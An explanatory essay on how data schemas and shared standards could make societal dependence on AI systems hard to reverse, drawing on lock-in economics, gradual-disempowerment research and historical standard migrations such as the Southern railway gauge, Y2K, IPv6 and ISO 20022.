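# How interface and data standards can make reliance on AI hard to reverse

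## What does it mean to say that data formats can make AI irreversible?

Economists call it lock-in when people stay with a product because leaving would cost too much. The term usually describes dependence on one supplier, such as a cloud company. Some researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence fear a larger version, in which a society can no longer do some of its work without AI. Data formats could help bring this about. An organisation that hands work to AI has to set the formats in which the system receives information and returns answers. Other organisations then build on those formats, and after some years going back may cost more than anyone will spend. How worrying this is depends on what "irreversible" means and on who would take over the work if the AI stopped.

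In a hypothetical town, the benefits office helps people on low incomes with their rent. Claimants fill in an eight-page paper form that ends with a box headed "anything else we should know", and clerks read the completed forms. The office later replaces the form with a 300-field electronic record. The claimant's AI agent, a program built on a language model that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, fills in the record from bank statements and a tenancy agreement. The office's agent reads the record and proposes a decision.

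An interface is the agreed way for a person or system to send requests to another system and get answers. The paper form and the counter where people handed it in were both interfaces. The new arrangement is an API (application programming interface), an interface meant for software rather than people. The list of 300 fields, with the rules for what each may contain and how they relate, is a schema. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026), a paper on software design, contrasts the "ambiguous, flexible" input of interfaces for people with the "structured, validated" input of interfaces for agents. Moving from the first kind to the second removes things like the box headed "anything else we should know".

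The office also reports its decisions to a national ministry every month, and the ministry now requires them in the same 300 fields. A reporting format is a schema that one body must use when it submits information to another, along with the rules for submitting it. Neighbouring towns then copy the schema, landlords' software starts to produce data in it, and a bank adds a button that exports data in it. The schema is now a standard, which is an interface or schema that many parties share, either by formal agreement or because most of them already use it. An open standard is one that anyone may read and implement and that no single supplier controls.

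### Leaving for what?

Suppose a council wants to stop using its AI system after five years. It could switch to another AI supplier, go back to ordinary software that applies fixed rules to data fields and passes difficult cases to a clerk, or give the work back to people.

Most writing about lock-in is about the difficulty of switching suppliers. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), for example, distinguishes organisations that have tied their software to one platform, their computing infrastructure to one provider, or their whole way of producing software to one AI model. These are all forms of supplier lock-in, in which leaving a supplier costs more than the user will pay, even though rivals exist. The benefits office could remove all three and still be unable to process a claim without AI. This is dependence on AI as such, and its remedy is a human fallback, an arrangement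 for people to do the work when the AI system stops.

Progress on one of the two problems can leave the other untouched or make it worse. In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr (2025) argue that AI is about to make supplier lock-in much weaker. They focus on interoperability, the ability of systems from different makers to exchange data and use it correctly. Language models can match the fields in one schema to those in another and write the adapter, the program that translates between them. Where a company offers no API, an agent can click through its website as a person would. The best success rate on WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, rose from about 9% in March 2023 to about 72% in January 2026, compared with 78% for people. Marro and Torr concede that lock-in may reappear among the companies that supply the agents.

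If they are right, the benefits office can change AI supplier fairly cheaply, which is useful. But switching this way uses more AI and doesn't return any work to human clerks. The adapter may run as ordinary code once a model has written it, but it will need repair whenever a format changes, and a model will probably do that too.

Going back from AI to ordinary software gets less attention than the other options and may often be the easiest, since tidy, validated fields are what rule-based programs need. It fails where a field holds something only a language model can readily produce or use, such as a two-page narrative of the household's circumstances.

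### Three meanings of "irreversible"

In the strict sense, a change is irreversible if nobody can undo it, however much effort they put in. Data formats rarely have this effect. A council, for example, can always go back to printing its forms. Even if the last official who understood the old rules has died and the files make no sense without the software, people could write new rules and learn them.

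In a weaker and more useful sense, reliance on AI is irreversible when going back costs more than anyone will pay. Economists use the term switching cost for everything a user must spend or lose to move from one system to another. For the office, this would include hiring and training clerks, converting old records, and running two systems side by side for a year or so. Economic theory gives a fairly exact condition for when such costs keep a user from switching.

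In other cases, going back is possible, and perhaps not very expensive, but only if many parties do it together. The office cannot drop the schema while the ministry requires it and the bank exports data in no other format, though each might manage if they all left at the same time. An office in this position needs a law, or at least a committee, to coordinate the change, rather than the money that would help an office that cannot afford to leave.

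Having the legal power to switch an AI system off does not guarantee that reliance on it can be reversed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might end or disempower civilisation, describes how people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. It calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost their influence and will never have a realistic way to restore it. A high replacement cost does not meet that standard by itself, because someone may one day decide to pay it.

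### The argument in steps

The claim that data formats can make reliance on AI irreversible runs roughly as follows.

1. Organisations fit their data formats to AI systems.
2. Other organisations build on those formats.
3. The route by which people used to do the work decays.
4. The cost of leaving AI therefore rises.
5. Nobody ever decides that the change should be permanent.

The last premise explains why the mechanism is hidden. In the benefits office, every choice had a decent reason. The schema cut waiting times, and the ministry wanted figures it could compare between towns. The printing contract lapsed because hardly anyone asked for the form, and when two clerks retired, the council spent their salaries on something else. No minutes record a decision to make the AI permanent, so nobody had an occasion to object.

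The opposite has happened on the web. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), the web suits people and obstructs AI agents because of three decades of design decisions, "each reasonable in isolation", and no one set out to keep machines away. Offices could presumably come to obstruct people in the same way. But the example also suggests that such design may be reversible, since engineers have noticed the problem with the web and are now working to undo it.

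*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest explanation of why it would matter if the office could never go back, even if it paid the right people the right amounts. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well partly because people control them deliberately, such as through voting and consumer choice, and partly because these systems need people in order to function. A state that lives on taxes has a reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. It also needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and officials, who apply the rules with some discretion. States that need their citizens less are less responsive to them, and the paper gives the example of countries that live on oil revenue.

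If AI takes over the work, institutions no longer need people to do it, and on this argument people lose much of their influence as a result. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. Companies and governments adopt AI because it is cheaper or better, and those who hold back fall behind. The loss of influence also spreads from the economy to politics, since economic power brings political influence, which can then protect the economic power. Kulveit and colleagues call the likely result "effectively irreversible", which is closer to the senses of excessive cost and failed coordination than to strict impossibility. In the benefits office, it would mean losing the clerk who sees that a rule is producing absurd results and makes a fuss about it.

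Kulveit and colleagues come close to discussing data formats in one passage, where they warn that if AI systems come to draft and interpret the law, the resulting rules might "optimize for machine-compatibility over human understanding", and citizens could not navigate them without AI. They place this among their more extreme scenarios, and they are writing about legislation rather than schemas, but a reporting format is also a kind of rule, and hardly anyone reads it. Elsewhere they compare needing AI to access culture to needing lawyers to deal with the legal system today. The comparison is partly comforting, because societies have lived for centuries with rules that most people cannot follow unaided, but in those societies people depended on other people for help, not on AI.

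Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of this type contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society slides towards catastrophe without serious resistance, whereas real societies argue, organise and sometimes reverse course. This seems a fair criticism of the premise that nobody decides. Claimants who cannot reach a human will complain, and some of them will find a journalist or a judge. The reply must be that people need something to oppose, and a revised list of fields is hard to organise against. Jedlička still counts lock-in and path dependence (the way the order of earlier choices affects the present outcome) among the forces that will shape what happens.

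### What the premises rest on

Anyone can check whether organisations are fitting their formats to AI, because this is a question about engineering. *RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), a World Bank study of 166 countries, describes some early moves. The US Government Publishing Office has opened a trial service through which AI agents can query official documents. India has done the same for official statistics, going from seven statistical products to 21, and Japan's Digital Agency now treats publishing government data as preparation for training AI. Some researchers want much more of this. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) calls for a new class of web interface made specifically for agents.

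This shift is still at an early stage, however. The American and Indian services only retrieve information, and the American one runs alongside the existing website. Jordan and colleagues tested chatbots on questions about public services and agents on finding out how to get a birth certificate. The chatbots scored higher in every country, by an average of 2.37 points on a ten-point scale. Most governments have clearly not rebuilt themselves around agents. The study also suggests that a service fitted to AI isn't necessarily closed to people, because the changes that help AI systems, such as clear pages at stable addresses, usually help human readers too. The claim that the human route deteriorates therefore needs separate evidence. Some of that evidence comes from engineering, including arithmetic on how many cases a clerk can handle, and some comes from psychology, since people lose skills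 they don't practise.

The idea that a shared format becomes more costly to leave as others build on it comes from the economics of switching costs and network effects (a network effect is the rise in a system's value to each user as more others use it). This theory is decades old and was developed for technologies other than AI. It applies only if there is a shared format, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that the companies providing agents may not converge on common standards. *The Closing Window* (2026) expects that the most visible costs to a country of restraining further AI development will grow as AI spreads through its economy, military and daily life.

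The rest is conjecture, because it relies on predictions about institutions: that nobody will decide, or notice in time, and that what happens in one benefits office will happen across a society. There is also no settled definition of what to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks for a formal framework that would clearly define gradual disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in people's actual use of AI assistants, but it studies individuals, and it describes the process in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent and structural than the one it examines.

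Nobody appears to have tested the whole chain against data, but several people have built mathematical models of parts of it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts a classic model of technological lock-in. In this version, the quality of AI output falls once too many users rely on it and errors spread unchecked, yet each user still gains by adopting it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses two linked equations to track human capability and delegation to AI. Past a threshold, the decline in human capability reinforces itself. The paper calls for randomised trials to measure the rates on which this result depends.

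The closest thing to a test is the model in Lambiotte's *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026). Each person in the model works either with or without AI. Someone working without AI earns *s*, their skill, which lies between 0 and 1. Someone working with AI earns a fixed benefit *b*, regardless of skill. Skill rises towards 1 with practice and falls towards 0 with reliance on AI, and people tend to copy others who earn more than they do.

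A population of experts takes up AI only if *b* exceeds 1, meaning that AI beats expert work, but a population that already relies on AI gives it up only if *b* falls below a much lower threshold, 0.32 in the main example. Between these thresholds, people stay where they are, so a population can keep using AI worth 0.6 even though its members would earn 1 if they still had their skills. A person who gives up AI alone starts with almost no skill, earns little, and usually goes back to AI before anyone copies them. If enough people held out long enough to relearn the work, the others would follow, so this is a kind of irreversibility that only joint action can undo.

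A temporary advantage is enough to produce lasting reliance on AI. In a version of the model with a little random switching, Lambiotte temporarily raised the benefit of AI from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might. When the increase lasted 15 units of time, none of the simulated populations stayed with AI after it ended. When it lasted 16 units, 30% did, and at 17 units, all did. If people reconsider their habits about once a week, 17 units is roughly four months.

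Lambiotte did not calibrate the model against data, so the four months is an illustration, not a forecast. The model also leaves out data formats. A person in it who gives up AI only has to relearn the job, without facing a ministry that refuses the paper form or a bank that requires 300 fields. Adding those obstacles would presumably make it harder to go back, but the model doesn't show how much harder.

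## When does economics predict that users will be trapped by a standard?

Economists developed the theory of shared formats in the 1980s by studying typewriters, railways and video recorders. Its basic rule is that a user leaves a system when the present value of the gain from leaving exceeds the switching cost. Present value is what future gains are worth today, given that people prefer money now to money later. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent annual gain has a present value of 20 times the yearly amount.

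Suppose ten agencies exchange records in one format and a better format exists. Switching would cost each agency 4 million. If all ten switched, each would gain 0.5 million a year, worth 10 million today, and end up 6 million ahead. An agency that switched alone would gain only 0.1 million a year, worth 2 million today, because it would have to keep translating records for the other nine. It would end up 2 million behind, so no agency wants to go first even though all ten would benefit from switching together.

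In game theory, staying with the standard is called a Nash equilibrium because nobody gains by switching alone. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995), an online notebook on the subject, adds that such an equilibrium can be inefficient, meaning that everyone would be better off if they all switched together, even after paying to do so.

If the annual gain rises evenly with the number of agencies that leave, the first group to move needs only four of the ten. Each would gain about 0.23 million a year, worth 4.7 million, and the other six would then have reason to follow. With three, each agency's gain is worth only 3.8 million and the move fails.

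The result also depends on how far ahead the agencies look. If they count only the first five years of benefits, even a joint move is worth about 2.2 million to each of them, well below the cost, so better coordination would not lead them to move.

### Why sensible users might still not move

Ten well-informed agencies might escape without any help. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) concluded that an industry cannot get stuck with an inferior standard if all the firms have the same preferences and complete information. Suppose the agencies decide one after another. If nine have left, the tenth will follow, because it would spend 4 million to gain 10 million. The ninth can foresee this, so it will leave if eight have left, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier agency, back to the first.

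Agencies get trapped only when they are unsure whether the others want to switch. An agency may suspect that the others would gain less than it would, or that several have just paid for new software. If it expects fewer than three others to follow, it stays with the old standard, and the others may be staying for the same reason. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia". Talking to each other may partly solve the problem, so a meeting could help the agencies more than a subsidy would.

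Switching to a new standard is harder when it has to happen gradually. Farrell and Saloner modelled this case in *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986). Early movers suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else, while the last agency to leave finds the others already converted. The model can also produce the opposite problem, "excess momentum", in which a new standard takes over too readily and strands users of the old one. A council that still accepted paper forms after every bank and landlord had switched to the 300-field record would be stranded in this way. Farrell and Saloner also found that a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently.

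Switching costs also give a supplier power over prices, which Farrell and Klemperer (2006) survey together with network effects. If one company sells the software for the old format, it can raise its annual charge by almost 0.1 million per agency before any agency would leave on its own. Companies that expect this will sell cheaply at first to win customers and recover the money later. But this power depends on having few rivals. If five AI companies can all read the format, competition holds the price down, and agencies that can't work without AI can still pay a fair price for it. Dependence on AI may therefore not raise prices the way lock-in to a single supplier tends to.

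### How one standard takes the whole market

The ten agencies already share a format. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) explains how one technology can become the common choice partly by luck. An earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), gives the steps.

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each must choose A or B at once and keep it. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology improves with use, so both kinds of buyer get more from it the more people have already adopted it. With invented numbers, the payoffs might be these:

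| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who prefers A | 20 + 2 for each earlier adopter of A | 11 + 2 for each earlier adopter of B |
| Buyer who prefers B | 11 + 2 for each earlier adopter of A | 20 + 2 for each earlier adopter of B |

At first all buyers follow their own taste, so the lead shifts at random, as if decided by coin tosses. Eventually one technology, say B, gets five adopters ahead by chance. That lead adds 10 to B's 11, which beats A's 20, so even buyers who prefer A now choose B, and no one buys A again. With these numbers, one technology gets five ahead after 25 buyers on average.

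Just after that point, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 would bring the next A-lover back to A. After a hundred more buyers, the subsidy would have to exceed 201. Arthur concluded that the outcome is hard to predict, hard to change with ordinary taxes or subsidies, and possibly inefficient, because the losing technology might have improved faster if more people had used it.

Buyers in Arthur's model never reconsider their choice, so the model explains why newcomers all choose the same technology but not why existing users can't leave. It also assumes that improvements never run out, and Arthur notes that both technologies can survive if they level off. The working paper suggests that in the most common real case, people adopt a technology because it suits their circumstances, other equipment is built around it, and then the circumstances change. The benefits office and its schema are closer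 to this case than to the coin tosses.

For a shared format, future users matter as much as past ones. An agency choosing a schema today wants to know which schema the banks will be using in five years. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) is the usual reference for such network effects. Expectations can then be self-fulfilling. If most agencies believe that a format designed for AI agents will win, they will adopt it, and it will win even if they had little reason to believe it would.

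### The QWERTY dispute

The theory's most famous example is the typewriter keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. Later designs removed the problem, and some had a more sensible layout. But touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, typists learned it on QWERTY machines, and by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

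David named three conditions for this kind of lock-in. First, the parts of the system depend on each other, as a keyboard depends on typists who know it. Second, the system gets cheaper for everyone as more people use it. Third, people cannot easily undo their investments, such as the typists' training. Changing a keyboard layout cost manufacturers less than retraining cost typists, so manufacturers built the layout typists already knew.

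David also made the stronger claim that the market had chosen "the wrong system". The main evidence was US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which reportedly found that retraining typists on a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak in the 1930s, paid for itself within ten days.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse than the Dvorak keyboard. The Navy study comparing the two measured the Dvorak typists' improvement from their first test to their last, but the QWERTY typists' from the average of their first four tests to the average of their last four. Averaging the first four tests by itself cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, reportedly ran the experiment. *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) summarises Liebowitz and Margolis's argument for general readers.

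A better-controlled government study in the 1950s retrained ten typists on Dvorak's layout. They needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who got extra practice on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also found reports of typing contests from 1888 and 1889 in which rival machines did well, so QWERTY had faced real competition.

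Dvorak's layout may still be slightly faster. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced typists type common letter pairs on both keyboards and found a 4% advantage for Dvorak. Even if that advantage carried over to ordinary text, someone who types for four hours a day would need about 650 working days to recover 100 hours of retraining, so few people would switch, and it would be reasonable not to.

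So Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have won the argument about the keyboard. But David's three conditions still stand, because they explain why a standard lasts whether or not it is the best one. David had also said from the start that the keyboard story could not establish how much of the world works this way. Applied to AI, the third condition is partly reassuring. Software is now cheap to adapt and people are still expensive to retrain, so AI agents should adapt to forms and websites made for people, as the typewriter companies fitted their machines to typists. That pressure lasts only while there are plenty of trained people, and in the benefits office it ended when the clerks retired.

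### Three degrees of path dependence

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, came out of the dispute and separates three claims that writers on lock-in often treat as one.

- First-degree path dependence: an early choice is costly to leave, but it was a good choice.
- Second-degree: the choice turned out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
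- Third-degree: people knew, or could have known, of a better option that was feasible, and they did not take it.

Only the third is an error that someone could have remedied, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare in markets because somebody has to see the better option and yet fail to profit from it. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, although B is better once enough people use it. Liebowitz and Margolis treat A and B as sites owned by landlords and calculate that, with 100 tenants to come, B's landlord could afford to spend 2,090 on attracting them and A's landlord only 1,450. Patents can give the owner of a technology a similar reason to subsidise its first users.

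Their real-world example is the video recorder. Sony's Beta format had almost no competition in the US for nearly two years. VHS, which offered longer playing times, launched there in 1977 and was outselling Beta within months. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

The weak point in this scheme is the word "feasible", because Liebowitz and Margolis count the cost of organising a move among the costs of moving. The ten agencies would gain 60 million between them by leaving. If a committee could arrange this for 5 million, staying is a third-degree error, but if arranging it would cost 70 million, they are right to stay. People seldom measure the cost of organising a move, so a critic could fairly complain that almost any surviving standard will pass the test.

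How much path dependence someone must show depends on how strong a claim they are making about AI. First-degree path dependence, which is everywhere, could be enough to make reliance on AI hard to reverse. The second degree is enough for people to regret that reliance, and it fits a story in which every choice had a decent reason and nobody foresaw the result. Those who want governments to take precautions now need to show the third degree, which means showing that some precaution is available, that people can recognise its value today, and that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Published warnings such as *Gradual Disempowerment* make it harder to plead ignorance later, although being warned of a result is not the same as knowing it will happen.

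The market remedies that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on look weak here. Nobody owns the option of dealing with a person at a benefits office, so nobody stands to profit by subsidising it, and citizens' loss of influence has no market price. Governments do have an advantage over Sony, because a ministry can order all ten agencies to change on the same day. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists following a leader as one of four ways to reach a common format, alongside separate choices by each user, negotiation in a standards body, and converters.

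### Models of AI lock-in

Two papers from 2026 extend this economics to AI. Both are models, and neither measures anything.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* changes the payoff in Arthur's model. When *n* people use AI, each of them gets

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

Here *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort of getting them, *n* is the number of users, and *r* is the benefit from each additional person doing things the same way. *P* starts to fall once *n* passes a threshold, partly because people lose the ability to spot errors, but the shared benefit, *rn*, can outweigh the loss. If each new user lowers *P*/*C* by 0.05 and adds 0.08 through *r*, the net gain of 0.03 gives everyone a reason to join even as the results get worse.

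The paper treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, which is harder to solve than the ten agencies' problem. Once all the agencies have moved, none wants to go back alone, so they only have to agree on a date. In a prisoner's dilemma, each user gains by skipping the checks even when everyone else is careful, so an agreement also needs enforcement. However, the paper assumes both the benefit *r* and the fall in quality, and it has no matching equation for people who work without AI, so we can't use it to predict when they would leave.

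Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model how switching costs affect safety. A vendor decides how much to spend on preventing harm, and a customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. Monitoring is worthwhile only if evidence of a fault gives the customer some recourse, such as compensation or a believable threat to leave. The model divides this recourse by 1 + *s*, where *s* is the switching cost. Customers who can't easily leave therefore monitor less, so the vendor faces less risk of a penalty and spends less on prevention.

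In the worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing. It is 0.37 with a high switching cost (*s* = 9) and 0.27 with a low one (*s* = 1). Strong enough independent audits bring it to zero at any switching cost, so in this model audits can reduce the probability of harm more than easier switching can.

Burnat and Davidson assume one vendor, one period, and a level of risk that everyone knows, and they did not fit the numbers to data. They also assume a switching cost instead of deriving it, so the model shows what lock-in might do but not how a data format creates it. The model covers only lock-in to a supplier and leaves out customers who could return the work to people, though they would presumably have some of the same leverage.

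Coordination failure can also leave organisations with too little AI. According to the health care model in *The partial adoption trap* (2026), the technologies that would most benefit a whole health system are the most likely to get stuck at partial adoption, because their benefits depend on many clinicians changing how they work.

Like Marro and Torr, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that AI will lower the cost of switching, so the main remaining obstacles will be data that users cannot export and partners who refuse to move. If the cost for each of the ten agencies fell from 4 million to below 2 million, any of them could profit from leaving even if the others stayed. But this would not lower the cost of returning the work to people.

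## How have users escaped from entrenched standards before?

Large groups of users have left several entrenched standards, some within days and others over decades, although in theory users can stay stuck with a standard that all of them would gain by leaving. American railways changed the width of their tracks, programmers repaired the two-digit year, banks replaced the format of their payment messages, and internet companies are about halfway through replacing the internet's addresses. None of the old standards involved AI, but thousands of organisations or machines relied on each.

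### The Southern railway gauge

A railway's gauge is the distance between its rails. In most of the American South it was 5 feet, which was 3.5 inches wider than the gauge in most of the country. No authority chose it. *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* (Puffert, 2000) traces it to one early line, the Charleston and Hamburg. Some American engineers had learned from British practice only that rails should be about five feet apart, and 5 feet was a round number. Most of the South's other pioneering lines used the narrower gauge, but they stayed small, while Charleston's merchants promoted a route that reached the Mississippi in 1857. Railways that wanted to connect with that route copied its gauge. The process resembles Arthur's model with geography added, since a railway's choice of gauge depended more on what its neighbours used than on what most railways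 in the country used.

By the 1880s, the South had well over 13,000 miles of this track, and locomotives and cars built to fit it. At the region's borders, workers raised each car on a steam hoist and swapped its wheel sets for ones of the other width. Changing one car took a few minutes, but a whole train could wait much longer. The mismatched cars had to run slowly and could tip over on curves.

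The cost of these stops grew as traffic between regions increased. Some railways then began to abandon the old gauge. The Illinois Central converted 548 miles in 1881, and other lines followed in 1882 and 1885, which put competing routes still on the old gauge at a disadvantage.

The rest converted together. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, stresses that these railways were running a cartel, a fact most accounts leave out. The Southern Railway and Steamship Association fixed freight rates and denied through traffic to railways that refused to join. At its convention in July 1885, members decided to convert, and in February 1886 they set the dates for 31 May and 1 June. They chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, half an inch wider than the national standard but close enough for trains to use both.

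When Southern railroads changed gauge in 1886, crews of about 25 men pulled out spikes, moved one rail three inches inwards and spiked it down again. *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886*, a participant's account in the Scientific American Supplement, describes a rehearsal a week earlier on about 200 miles of track, where men from other divisions watched and helped. Some lines offered prizes to the fastest crews, who then drove too few spikes. Freight across the South stopped for practically three days.

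Gross puts the cost of the change at $1.2 million or more (about $31 million in today's money), while Puffert's figure of $150 a mile would make it nearly $2 million. One railway spent about 1.6 times the annual cost of its hoists and transfer clerks, so the change paid for itself in under two years. It was cheap because most of a railway's investment was in the roadbed, which could stay as it was. An organisation whose main investment is in trained staff or old records might not be able to switch as cheaply.

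Gross uses a small model to explain why the cartel mattered. Goods from the North pass over a border railway and then an interior one. If the border railway converts alone, the break in gauge moves down the line and long-distance freight gains nothing. If the interior railway converts alone, it adds a second break. Both gain if they convert together, so they need to coordinate. But if two rival routes both convert, competition makes them pass the savings on to customers in lower prices, and they never recover the cost of converting. A cartel can coordinate the conversion and keep the savings.

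The records fit this account. On the shorter routes in Gross's sample, the railways' share of freight rose from 40% to 56% as steamships lost share, but freight rates didn't fall and total shipments didn't grow faster than on longer routes. Shares in the Louisville & Nashville, a border railway, gained 17 percentage points more than the market's movements would predict. So the escape worked, but its organisers seem to have kept most of the benefit.

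Gross concedes that the South might eventually have converted without a cartel, though perhaps later and more gradually. Railways in other regions converted through mergers, leases and side payments. Two American companies paid much of the cost when a Canadian line between them laid a third rail for standard-gauge trains. This supports Liebowitz and Margolis's view that people find ways to profit from fixing an inefficient standard. The South switched to the narrower gauge because it had the larger network, even though most railway engineers today would slightly prefer a broader one.

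### The two-digit year

In the 1950s and 1960s, computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored only the last two digits of a year, so 1968 became 68. They expected the problem to disappear as owners replaced their equipment, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. But new programs often had to read old files, so programmers kept using two-digit years even after memory became cheaper. In the 1990s, many systems and a huge amount of data still used two-digit years (Thomas, 2017).

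The approach of the year 2000 forced a change in how programs handled two-digit years. A program that read 00 as 1900 would get ages, interest and expiry dates wrong, and nobody could postpone the deadline. Programmers had decades of notice, yet GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, singled out the problem only in February 1997. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body sponsored by the United Nations, worked to limit the damage worldwide, but each system's owners were responsible for repairing it.

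There were two main ways to fix systems that stored years as two digits. Date expansion meant rewriting every stored year with four digits and changing every program that used it. Windowing kept the two digits and added a rule for reading them, such as treating years below 20 as 20xx and the rest as 19xx, so that 15 means 2015 and 68 means 1968.

The response to the Y2K problem lasted more than five years, according to the National Academies. Estimates of the worldwide cost started at around $200 billion, and a forecast in *Y2K cost savings will prove expensive* (1999) ranged from $600 billion to $1.6 trillion. These estimates vary widely, but they all suggest that the response cost far more than moving the Southern rails. In its final report, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (2000) found that most documented failures in the US had been "minor, localized, and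 short-lived". Either successful repairs or an exaggerated threat could explain this. Thomas, who has written about the lessons of Y2K, considers the response largely successful.

An organisation that repaired its own payroll system got most of the benefit whatever others did, so organisations didn't have to act together. They needed to agree only on the files they exchanged. The two-digit year was entrenched mainly by the cost of switching, and much less by the need to coordinate.

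### From IPv4 to IPv6

Every device on the internet needs a numerical address. Engineers defined one address system, IPv4, around 1981, with room for about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than the number of people now alive. In the 1990s they designed a successor, IPv6, with a practically unlimited supply. By then, networks, software and websites around the world relied on IPv4. The two systems do not work together directly, so a device with only an IPv6 address needs a translator to reach a website with only an IPv4 address.

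A shortage of IPv4 addresses has encouraged the move to IPv6 but hasn't forced it. No one has the authority to turn IPv4 off, and no one has set a date for doing so. Most networks that adopt IPv6 still run IPv4 too. Network address translation (NAT) also lets many devices share one IPv4 address, so a household with a dozen devices may need only one. ThreatCluster's *IPv6 Traffic Surges to 50% for a Day, Highlighting Adoption Trends*, a summary of press reports, attributes the slow uptake to NAT and to IPv6's lack of compelling new features.

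Google has measured the share of its users who connect over IPv6 since 2008. According to Ford's *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*, that share first passed half on 28 March 2026, when it reached 50.10%. A year earlier it was about 46%. ThreatCluster cites lower figures of 43% from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, and 40% from the network company Cloudflare. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, objects that Google's number reflects "us humans looking at youtube" and points to a large exchange in Seattle where IPv6 carries only about 10% of traffic. These figures don't really conflict, because they measure different things, such as people's connections and the volume of data. Uptake also varies widely between regions (APNIC, *Google hits 50% IPv6*, 2026).

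The cost of moving from IPv4 to IPv6 is hard to total because network operators have spread it over decades of buying equipment and running both systems. An early adopter gains little, since it still needs IPv4 as long as some of the sites and customers it wants to reach have only IPv4.

### Bank payments and ISO 20022

Banks usually send instructions for international payments through Swift, a bank-owned cooperative. Swift's older message format, MT, dates from the 1970s, according to BeInCrypto. It relied heavily on free text, which bank staff often had to interpret. The Finance Magnates article *SWIFT’s ISO 20022 Cutover Approaches as Blockchain Connections Point to Next Phase* reports that more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries use the network. Their payment software had to handle MT messages.

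The replacement, ISO 20022, is an open standard that puts each piece of information in its own field. The International Organization for Standardization published it in 2004. Europe's system for euro transfers adopted it within a few years, and many countries' domestic systems followed in the 2010s. Cross-border payments switched later, according to Payment Expert (2025). The immediate pressure to switch came from Swift, whose board set an end date for the old format and reconfirmed it in 2024.

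Swift let banks use both formats from March 2023 to 22 November 2025. It had planned to start this coexistence period in November 2022, according to FST Media, but it kept to the original end date. Swift's *ISO 20022 in bytes for payments* gives an adoption rate of 97% straight after the changeover, and by August 2026 Swift put the share of payment instructions in the new format at more than 98%. The changeover came 21 years after the standard was published and less than three years after coexistence began. No total cost seems to be public.

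The migration covers more than payment instructions. Banks can still send cancellation messages in the old format until November 2027, a year later than Swift first intended, and Swift's *CBPR+ Roadmap* (2026) includes phases that run to 2029. Addresses have caused the most trouble. Swift had planned to reject payments from November 2026 if they gave an address only as free text, without separate fields for town and country. In August it dropped that deadline because large parts of the industry, in every region, were not ready, and it promised an update on the timing by December. The Bank of England postponed its own November release to stay aligned, according to Payment Expert (2026), and the US Federal Reserve moved its release to November 2027, according to PYMNTS's *ISO 20022’s Next Phase Stalled by Corporate Data Gaps*.

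The delay is unsurprising. Before the 2025 changeover, the analyst Gareth Lodge told American Banker, in *Swift's line in the sand for a new payment message*, that no migration close to this size had ever been completely ready on time. Banks changed the format of their messages faster than they and their customers changed the data inside them. Even with new software, a bank can't always tell which part of a customer's old address is the town.

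### Four factors that made exit possible

| | Single authority or cartel | Fixed date | Cheap adapters | Benefit to those who move first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway gauge | Yes, a cartel | Yes, and the railways kept it | No, hoists were slow and costly | For some border lines |
| Two-digit year | No | Yes, and nobody could move it | Yes, windowing | Yes, their own systems kept working |
| IPv6 | No | No | Yes, address sharing | Little |
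| ISO 20022 | Yes, Swift | Yes for instructions, postponed for addresses | Yes, but Swift now charges for conversion | Limited until others can use the extra data |

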